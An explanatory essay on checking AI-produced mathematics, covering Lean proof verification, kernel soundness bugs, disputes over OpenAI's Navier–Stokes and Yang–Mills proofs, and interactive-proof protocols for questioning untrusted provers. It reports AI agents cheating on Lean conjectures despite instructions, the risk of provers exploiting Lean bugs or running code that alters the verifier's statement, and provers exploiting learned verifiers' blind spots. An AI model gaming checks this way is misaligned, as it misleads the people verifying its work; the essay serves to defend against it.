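The prover can also add *axioms*, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line. An unfinished step, marked *sorry*, has the same effect because Lean treats it as an axiom, even when it is deep in a file that the main theorem relies on.

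Rute wrote *Checking large AI generated projects* in September 2025, after an AI system called Gauss had produced a large Lean proof of a theorem about prime numbers. The paper lists the usual checks: whether the proof compiles, uses only the three standard axioms, and passes a separate recheck. Rute pointed out that a proof can pass all three even if the statement is wrong or the AI has exploited a bug in Lean.

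### The procedure

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* provides some evidence for this caution. It reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures stated in Lean and found that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to.

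A verifier who wants to guard against this can proceed as follows:

1. She writes the theorem and its definitions herself, with *sorry* in place of the proof. If possible, she uses a statement that somebody published before the claim. Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, released Lean versions of these seven famous problems in March 2025, long before any AI company claimed to have solved one, so nobody could have fitted them to a particular proof.
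2. She tests the definitions on simple cases. If her definition of a smooth flow excludes a fluid at rest, for example, it is wrong. She also asks a specialist to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.
3. She keeps the prover's file closed until the next step. Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put there, and that code could alter her own statement.
4. She runs *Comparator*, a program that builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer and exports it in a simpler format. Outside the sealed area, Comparator confirms that the prover's theorem and the definitions in it are the same as hers, and that the kernel accepts the proof.
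5. She gives Comparator a list of permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. It rejects a proof that uses any other, which catches both unfinished steps and added assumptions.
6. She has a second kernel check the proof too. Comparator works with one called nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in a different language.
7. She compares the theorem with the company's announcement.

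When a problem asks the prover to supply part of the statement, a person has to look at the answer as well. Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The prover has to define a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The verifier expects the definition to be "true" or "false", but the prover can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence then takes one step to prove, and Comparator accepts the proof.

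A public formal statement of a problem also makes false claims easier to answer. Rute (2025) described a proposal by Elliot Glazer to give every open problem in two public collections its own file. Anyone could then paste a supposed solution into Lean's online editor and point out if it fails to compile, changes the theorem or assumes extra axioms.

### Faults in the kernel

The procedure depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 Lean's developers had to fix two faults in the kernel within a week. Each fault let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which the program could then prove any statement at all.

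Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the malicious program had to run alongside the kernel, where it could already have cheated in cruder ways, and Comparator was not affected. Ramana Kumar found the second fault, which was more serious because it worked even against Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that nanoda did not share it. However, nanoda had a different fault at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

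An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger either fault, since each takes a deliberate construction. A system that has learned to do whatever makes Lean accept its proof is a greater concern. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* sets out a wager on whether an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator despite a flaw that takes at least two days to find, even with experienced Lean programmers discussing the proof. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Whenever somebody corrects the kernel, a verifier can at least recheck an old proof, which takes little work compared with refereeing it again.

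### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a fluid can. The company first described the result to reporters on a call, before anyone outside could check it, and then published its paper and a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

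The official problem has four versions, and a solution to any one of them counts. Versions A and B say that flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. According to Scientific American, most experts leave out the force when they state the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow can break down. Someone who reads that OpenAI has solved the problem may therefore think that a flow can break down without an outside force, which the proof doesn't show.

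The Lean proof persuaded mathematicians much faster than the paper did. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and the consensus was that the proof was correct, but that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that people still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the intended one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told the magazine he was thrilled and called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story for developing the strategy behind the proof. The two had built blowups by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force they needed was not smooth.

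### The dispute over unpublished drafts

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using the same strategy with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, together with a Lean proof. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Buckmaster told NPR he believed somebody had tipped OpenAI off about their approach. He also asked whether their private work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had played a part.

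OpenAI acknowledges that it started its project on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported the same denial from Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, who said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. OpenAI's Euler result also needs no outside force, whereas the pair's does.

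Howlett noted that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. This is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic strategy and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four versions of the problem. The timing is more suggestive, but OpenAI's account also explains it, since a rumour that a problem has been solved is a reason to try it. Determining whether the system copied would require access to OpenAI's training data and logs. The Lean proof isn't evidence either way, because it would be equally valid whether or not the system had seen the drafts.

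### A wrong proof that became a correct one

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the argument in OpenAI's Lean proof differs from the one in its paper. They first used the polynomial from the start of this section to show how this can happen.

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of the inequality and asked to write the argument in Lean. In that proof, the polynomial is factored as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are stated to be at least 0. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 but the polynomial is 1. The second claim is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

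Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how such systems work. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards the AI for keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

One mismatch between OpenAI's paper and the Lean version is in a lemma about a function F that repeats in two directions. The lemma gives another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction equals F, and limits how sharply this new function can vary. The paper controls the new function's first m derivatives (repeated rates of change) using m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the Lean version uses m + 5.

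The extra derivative comes from how the two versions add up an infinite series. Both split F into waves of different frequencies. In the paper, the bound on a wave's contribution shrinks like 1/r³ as the frequency r increases, and in the Lean version it shrinks like 1/r⁴. The number of waves with frequency close to r grows in proportion to r, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/r² and 1/r³. Both sums are finite, so both bounds can be correct. But the Lean version assumes more about F, so its lemma is weaker. The final theorem is unaffected because Lean accepted a proof that uses the weaker lemma, but Lean hasn't checked the lemma in the paper.

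The second mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure using the size of the difference between the two flows, but the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem here, while the Lean proof uses a simpler case of the theorem and different inequalities. A mathematician would therefore have to check the paper's argument separately.

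Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. In *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code accurately expresses a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. These positions are compatible, though they differ over how much the mismatch between the Lean code and the paper matters. Under each, the theorem stands but the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. OpenAI's repository describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for the lemmas that other mathematicians might want to reuse.

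### Can a program check the translation?

A program that compared the Lean version with the written proof would save mathematicians a lot of work. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can do this for every text, because deciding what a text means can require solving an unsolvable problem.

In one example, a textbook gives an equation that contains a number n and several unknowns. It defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. If the equation is a + b = n, there is always a solution (a = n and b = 0), so N doesn't exist and r is meaningless. Yet Lean will accept a translation of the statement, because its usual function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then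 takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and the algebra works.

A faithful translator would have to notice that N doesn't exist and refuse. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether N exists. This holds even for a program with an oracle for the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. By adding conditions to the definition, they make the problem harder without any upper limit.

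The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A verifier only has to translate one theorem correctly, and she can take months over it. She can also write "if N exists" into the statement so everyone can see the assumption. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the general problem either, but they regularly formalise particular theorems successfully.

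In spring 2026, Meta said it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. It checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user found that the system's successes in algebraic geometry appeared to be exactly the results that Lean's library already contained.

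Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the difficulty, because somebody then has to check the translation. AI can still help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about the two passages they suspected in OpenAI's paper, it reported each discrepancy in about three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

The prize problem on Yang–Mills theory asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning roughly that it contains no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence, which it described as part of the problem. It gave the material to a committee of five outside physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the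 problem.

The committee spent its first weeks on the parts of the proof that a computer can't check. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statement with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the written one. A week later they said they were satisfied with the existence result, and they released the Lean code, which Mint put at around a million lines.

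In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues said that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". It didn't establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. In a simpler case, a theorem might state only that some theory obeys a list of general rules for quantum physics. A theory whose particles never affect each other can also obey those rules, so the kernel would correctly accept a proof that might establish nothing about the forces physicists care about.

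The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Mint reported that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but thought a proof of the mass gap was probably far off.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI has not solved even the existence half of the prize problem, because of how the proof arrives at the theory. Physicists can define Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points in space and time, and then make the grid ever finer. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of ever finer grids approaches a limit, but another sequence might approach a different one. In the same way, the list 1, −1, 1, −1, ... contains one sequence that stays at 1 and another that stays at −1. One can therefore know that such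 a limit exists and still know little about its properties.

Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem explicitly excludes existence proofs of this kind, unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit says that OpenAI has produced this kind of proof and has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. The committee's finding that OpenAI constructed Yang–Mills theory doesn't directly contradict him, because the construction may still not meet the conditions of the prize. Specialists would have to decide whether the properties OpenAI has proved are strong enough to satisfy the exception, which running Lean again can't settle.

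OpenAI had also announced constructions of the theory of quarks and of a "completion" of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces. Woit considers the second claim seriously misleading because the "completion" has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

He and others also criticised the committee for holding back the written proof while OpenAI's claims circulated in the press. Douglas and colleagues replied that their experience supported a short, fixed delay, because the delay had let them find the weak theorem and the missing credit before release. But they agreed that the group applying such a policy shouldn't be the one to set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of, stressing that this was not an endorsement. The delay improved the formal test,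 but for a month outsiders could read the claim without being able to examine the full argument behind it.

### The 722 manuscripts

Experts were willing to spend weeks on each of the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October are much harder to check because there are so many and most came without Lean proofs. The three known withdrawals all came from that group.

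All three withdrawn results lacked Lean proofs, as one would expect if Lean removes most errors, but three cases are weak evidence. If OpenAI had Lean proofs for 127 of its 372 families of results, and Lean made no difference to the chance of a withdrawal, all three would still lack Lean proofs about 29% of the time. Three out of 722 is an error rate only if somebody has checked all the others. The results with Lean proofs could still have formal statements that don't match the announced ones, as the first Yang–Mills theorem did, and a reader would discover this only by comparing the two.

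Checking the results that have no Lean proof depends on finding specialists willing to read them. Hindustan Times described the papers that AI companies have released in recent months as almost impenetrable to human minds. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at the Royal Society in October that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

### What a valid proof shows about the system

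If the verifier has checked the statement and the proof passes every step of the procedure, she can believe the theorem about as firmly as she believes anything in mathematics. If specialists had tried and failed to prove it, she also knows that the prover delivered something very hard to produce. The proof doesn't show her how the prover found it, and it may not contain the system's original argument, since a different model can write the Lean version. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to write the Lean version of a proof that a more capable internal model had found.

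She also can't tell from the proof how much people helped. OpenAI says its staff steered the agents considerably. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The mathematical steps may all have come from the agents, but the claim that 10,000 agents solved the problem leaves out the people who decided what the agents should work on.

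The Lean proof also doesn't show how much the work cost. The agents worked for about 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. NPR estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model. The implications for everyone else's research would be very different if the work had cost a hundred dollars.

A single valid proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. OpenAI ran its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other high-impact problems and a set of easier ones, and announced solutions to Navier–Stokes and Euler. The agents generated 300 billion tokens, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

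## Questioning the system when no short check exists

Suppose the roster vendor's system reports that April has no valid roster. The hospital's program can only check rosters, so it has nothing to check. The vendor could supply a formal proof that the 31 rules contradict each other, but in some cases even the shortest proof might be too long for any computer to store. According to lecture notes from MIT, researchers don't believe that every long computation has a proof much shorter than the computation itself.

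A verifier who can ask questions sometimes doesn't need a short proof. She asks random questions that the prover can always answer if the claim is true, but only by luck if it is false.

### Telling two networks apart

A network is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Two networks are the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a short certificate that they are the same, because anyone can apply it and compare the lines. If the networks are different, no renumbering works. The obvious way to show this is to try them all, but twenty points can be renumbered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that exists for every pair of different networks.

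As a small example, the first network could be a ring of six points and the second a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines, so counting points and lines doesn't distinguish them. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a test in the 1980s that works for networks of any size. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random and sends the prover the result. The prover has to say which network it came from.

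If the networks are different, a prover who can tell them apart is right every time. In this example, it only has to check whether the copy is in one piece. If the networks are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so it contains no information about the coin toss. The prover can only guess, however powerful it is, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

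Blind tastings work the same way. Someone who claims that two colas taste different can prove it, even to a person who can't taste any difference, by correctly naming the cola in an unmarked cup 20 times in a row.

The verifier must keep her coin tosses secret, because a prover that can read her random number generator can pass even if the two networks are identical. She must also shuffle thoroughly, because a prover may recognise a copy in which she renumbered only a few points. As in the roster test, she may want to allow a few mistakes. If she asks 100 questions and requires at least 80 correct answers, a guesser passes less than once in a billion attempts, while a system that is right 95% of the time almost always passes.

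All such tests depend on random questions. *iSMC* (2026) describes a program that checks designs against specifications and certifies its results by interaction. The paper notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier is random. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance and send it as an ordinary certificate.

Passing the test also shows that the prover can tell these two networks apart. This isn't very impressive, since free software can do it quickly for most networks.

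### Checking a sum without adding it up

The shuffling test works for only a few problems. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, works for any problem that somebody can turn into a suitable sum. A small example uses the formula

g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc.

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 12 over all combinations of 0 and 1 for a, b and c. There are only eight combinations, so the verifier could add up the values herself, but the protocol lets her avoid this.

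First, the prover replaces a with an unknown X and adds up the four combinations of b and c. The results are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1, so the prover sends the total, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier checks that this agrees with the claim by adding its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 1 and 11, to get 12.

The prover could have made up a polynomial that passes this check, so the verifier evaluates it at a random number, say 2, and gets 69. If the polynomial is genuine, the four values of g with a = 2 must add up to 69. She asks the prover to prove that, which is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable.

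The prover now replaces b with X and sums g over the two values of c, which gives 34 + X. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 34 and 35, add up to 69. She picks another random number, 3, and gets 37. In the last round the prover sends 16 + 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, and she checks that these add up to 37. She picks 6 and gets 46. All three variables now have values, so she can work out g(2, 3, 6) herself. It is 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches, so she accepts.

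Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum is 13. The correct first polynomial would fail the check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. At X = 2 this gives 71 instead of 69, so the prover now has another false claim to defend. It can send 34 + 3X, which passes the next check but gives 43 at X = 3 instead of 37. It can then send 16 + 11X, which gives 82 at X = 6. The verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6), gets 46 and rejects the claim.

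The prover escapes detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the verifier's random number. In the first round they agree only at X = 0, so the prover would have escaped if the verifier had picked 0. The prover therefore has to send each polynomial before it learns the number. The verifier can reveal the number immediately afterwards, so this protocol doesn't depend on her keeping a secret.

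Two different polynomials with no power above X³ agree in at most three places, and two different straight lines agree in at most one. In practice, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, which gives the verifier *p* numbers to choose from. The prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 3/*p* in the first round and 1/*p* in each of the others, or 5/*p* in total. For *p* = 101 this is about 5%, and for *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1 it is less than one in 10¹⁷. The prime must also be larger than any sum the prover might claim. With *p* = 101, for example, the sums 12 and 113 would leave the same remainder.

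With 60 variables instead of three, the sum has more than a quintillion terms, but the verifier needs only 60 rounds and one calculation of g. The prover's work is only a constant factor more than adding up the terms, according to an introduction to the protocol by ZKProof (2020). The introduction also shows how to use the protocol to count triangles in a network, which are groups of three points that are all joined to each other. For a network of a million points, the protocol takes about 60 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the size of the table that records which points are joined, so checking the count is faster than any known method of counting the triangles.

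Logical formulas can also be turned into sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The resulting formula equals 1 for every combination that satisfies the rules and 0 for every other, so adding its values over all combinations counts the solutions. The vendor's claim about April is then that this sum is zero. The hospital could check that claim without reading any deductions, but the prover would have to work through every combination of shifts, which for 400 nurses over a month is far more than any computer could do.

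### Chess and the reach of questioning

"White can force a win" means that White has a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a second move such that, whatever Black replies, and so on until checkmate. A complete certificate would list White's answer to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 legal replies at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ lines of play. A program could explore them one at a time and discard each line before starting the next, which would take little memory but far too much time.

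The class PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes chess on an n-by-n board if the rules limit the length of a game to a fixed power of n. Without that limit, the problem is harder and, as far as anyone knows, falls outside the class. The class IP contains the problems for which a fast verifier can check a single prover's "yes" by asking random questions. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the two classes contain the same problems.

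Questioning can't work for problems outside PSPACE, because a program with limited memory can go through every possible conversation and work out the best prover's chance of success. Shamir showed that it works for every problem in PSPACE by extending the sum-check protocol to moves and replies. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, "White wins after every reply" becomes a product of the values after each reply, which is 1 only if every value is 1. "White has a winning move" becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − value) over White's moves. But multiplying raises the powers in the formula, and after dozens of moves the prover's polynomials would be too long to send. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the prover can replace higher powers with first powers without changing any value at 0 or 1. The verifier checks each replacement at another random number.

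In theory, a verifier who plays chess badly could become almost certain, by questioning the system, that White can force a win on an enormous board. Losing to the system a thousand times would show her only that it plays better than she does.

In practice, a system that plays perfectly might still be unable to convince her. To answer her questions, it has to evaluate the formula at numbers such as a = 2, which don't correspond to any position on the board, so skill at chess doesn't help. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, calls the general protocol "extremely wasteful of prover resources". He writes that you might convince yourself a statement is true in a few months, yet not find an explanation that a verifier with limited attention can follow in a lifetime of trying. A system that fails to prove an answer interactively may still have the right answer.

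Later protocols require less work from the prover. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes one for computations that consist of many small steps, most of which can run in parallel. The prover's work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The prover has to show that it carried out the verifier's calculation correctly, so the protocol suits someone who has handed a known calculation to an untrusted computer. It is less useful for testing a system that claims to have found the answer by its own method.

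Micali's solution is a short certificate that exists for every computation and takes little more work to produce than the computation itself. However, false certificates may also exist, and the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find them. That assumption is reasonable for most provers, but it would be a poor one when testing a system that can supposedly break cryptography, because the certificates themselves depend on cryptography.

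### Asking a program about related inputs

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced *program checking*, in which a checker tests a program's answer on one input by running the program on related inputs. The checker almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects it if the answer is wrong, even if the program is right on every other input. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it.

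Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same, and it answers "different" for a particular pair. The verifier picks one of the two at random and shuffles it, as before, then asks the program whether the copy is the same as the first network. She repeats this several times. If the program's original answer was correct, a correct program will answer "same" whenever she shuffled the first network and "different" whenever she shuffled the second. If the two networks are the same, the program can't determine which one she shuffled, and its answers will soon depart from this pattern.

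If the program answers "same", the verifier can use it to find the renumbering. She attaches a distinctive chain of extra points to point 1 of the first network, then tries an identical chain on each point of the second network in turn until the program answers that the two enlarged networks are the same. The point where she stops corresponds to point 1. She leaves both chains in place and repeats the process for each remaining point, using a different chain each time. For networks of 100 points, she needs at most 5,050 questions. She then applies the renumbering and compares the lines herself. If the program rejects every candidate for some point, its answers are inconsistent and she rejects its original answer.

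A checker's advantage over Shamir's protocol is that the program only needs to solve the problem it claims to solve. But many problems have no known checker, including 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. When the answer is "yes", the verifier can find a solution by setting one variable at a time and asking the program whether the remaining formula still has one. When the answer is "no", she could use the sum-check protocol, but the program would then have to count solutions, which researchers believe is harder than deciding whether any exist. A program that decided 3-SAT perfectly might therefore be unable to prove its "no" answers.

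People often test AI models in a similar way, by rephrasing a question and seeing whether the answers agree. This catches careless mistakes, but a model that learned the same error from many sources may repeat it however they phrase the question. Consistency is much stronger evidence in the network test, because a program with the wrong answer provably can't stay consistent except by luck.

### The limits of a halting oracle

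In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. Suppose a company claims that its AI system can do this, and the verifier can question the system as an oracle.

If the answer is "it halts", she can in principle confirm it by running the program, but even a very short program can run for longer than the age of the universe before it stops. The system could tell her how many steps to expect, but she would still have to run them.

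If the system answers that a program never halts, running the program can't confirm this, because it might stop one step after the tester gives up. The tester can sometimes find a proof, as for a program that counts upwards forever. But no method of checking works for every program. Suppose every program that runs forever had a certificate proving this, which a computer could check. Anyone could then run a program while searching through all possible certificates. Eventually either the program would stop or a valid certificate would turn up, which would decide the halting problem, and Turing showed that to be impossible.

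Asking questions doesn't get around this. For any protocol with one prover and a fixed limit on the length of the conversation, a program could try all the conversations and calculate the best prover's chance of acceptance. If the protocol could confirm that a program never halts whenever that is true, this calculation would again solve the halting problem. A 2020 theorem known as MIP* = RE shows that a verifier who could question two separated provers sharing entangled quantum particles could quickly confirm that a program halts, however long it would run. She still couldn't confirm every true claim that a program never halts.

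The verifier can still catch a bad oracle. She can write programs whose behaviour she knows, disguise them and check whether the oracle's answers are right. A thousand correct answers would be good evidence about programs of that kind, but the interesting cases are different. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. An answer that this program never halts would amount to Goldbach's conjecture, and a good record on disguised programs would be a weak reason to believe it.

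### Models trained to prove their answers

The protocols above leave open how an AI model would learn to act as the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a student who can't solve an algebra question and asks a language model, which answers 42. He knows the model gets 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from this whether 42 is right. A *Self-Proving Model* gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

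The model's quality is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it convinces the verifier. If it succeeds on 96% of inputs and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, the model must be right on at least 95%. The 96% is an average, like the success rates in earlier sections, but soundness, the 1% limit on accepting a wrong answer, holds for every input. Soundness is a property of the verifier, which a person writes and proves sound before anyone trains the model. Training changes only the model, so a bad or even malicious model will have more of its answers rejected but is no more likely to get a wrong one accepted.

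Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *Transcript Learning*, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model produces its own attempts and learns from those the verifier accepts. The second method needs no recordings, but the model must already succeed occasionally or it has nothing to learn from. Rewarding language models for answers that a program can verify is now widespread, and Amit and colleagues regard this practice as an implementation of the second method.

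They tested both on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. It is 53 for 212 and 159. The model proves this by supplying the multipliers 1 and −1, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this sum and that 53 divides both numbers. No larger number can divide both, because any number that does must also divide their difference, 53. A model that answered 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212. If it answered 1, it would fail because no multipliers can give 1 when every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

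The models were tiny, with 6.3 million parameters, and worked on numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pairs of numbers that weren't in the training data, and measured how often they gave a correct answer and how often they also proved it.

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
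| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the multipliers. They made far more difference than verifier feedback. The feedback run took over a month on one graphics processor, while each of the runs that compared different numbers of steps took about 75 minutes. Even when the training examples showed only the first few steps, the models proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm could have finished in that many steps, so they were doing more than copying the steps they had seen.

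A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. With plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. In those cases, the model gave the right divisor but the wrong multipliers. With intermediate steps, about 65% of the rejected answers were still correct.

The theory covers conversations of any length, but in this experiment the model sends a single message and the verifier asks nothing. The proof is therefore an ordinary certificate for a problem that a pocket calculator can solve. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to supply certificates, but it doesn't show that a large one could learn to play the prover in Shamir's protocol. Each task also needed a separate model.

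The models that learned to prove their answers were slightly less accurate than the one that only gave answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests keeping the model that solves the problems unchanged and training a second one to argue for its answers. When the first model is wrong, the second has to argue for a wrong answer, so catching the error depends on the verifier.

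### Verifiers that learn

For many tasks, nobody can write a verification program and prove it sound. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore study *neural interactive proofs*, in which the verifier is a neural network. It is trained on labelled examples, such as code marked as meeting its specification or not, and learns what to ask the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day tried this on a small version of the network problem and on checking code with language models.

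A learned verifier can use clues that nobody knows how to write down, but its soundness has no mathematical guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A network that judges 99% of examples correctly may accept bad code every time in the remaining 1%, and a prover that learns which cases these are can exploit them. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish between training a verifier to do well on average and training it to do well in the worst case. Soundness requires the second, but training can only measure the worst case among the examples and provers it includes.

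Training can also settle on the wrong result. In an earlier design, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Its designers hoped that once neither side could improve, they would have a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, without restrictions that limit the design's power, the two networks can settle on something that isn't a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may exist that they wouldn't settle on. Their own protocol allows several rounds of questions and in theory covers all of PSPACE. With a second prover it covers even more, because the verifier can question the provers separately and compare their answers.

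### Claims without an exact definition

All the guarantees with a fixed verifier require the claim to be stated exactly. "April has no valid roster" is exact because the hospital has written down its 31 rules. The guarantees don't cover "April has no roster that the nurses would consider fair", whatever random numbers the verifier uses, because "fair" has no exact definition.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider claims that are exact except that they depend on an outside source, such as the web or a person's judgement. Shamir's theorem doesn't apply to these claims, because the protocol needs a formula for every step and there is no formula for what a web page contains. No general solution is possible, because when the result depends on every answer from the source, the verifier has to look up all of them herself.

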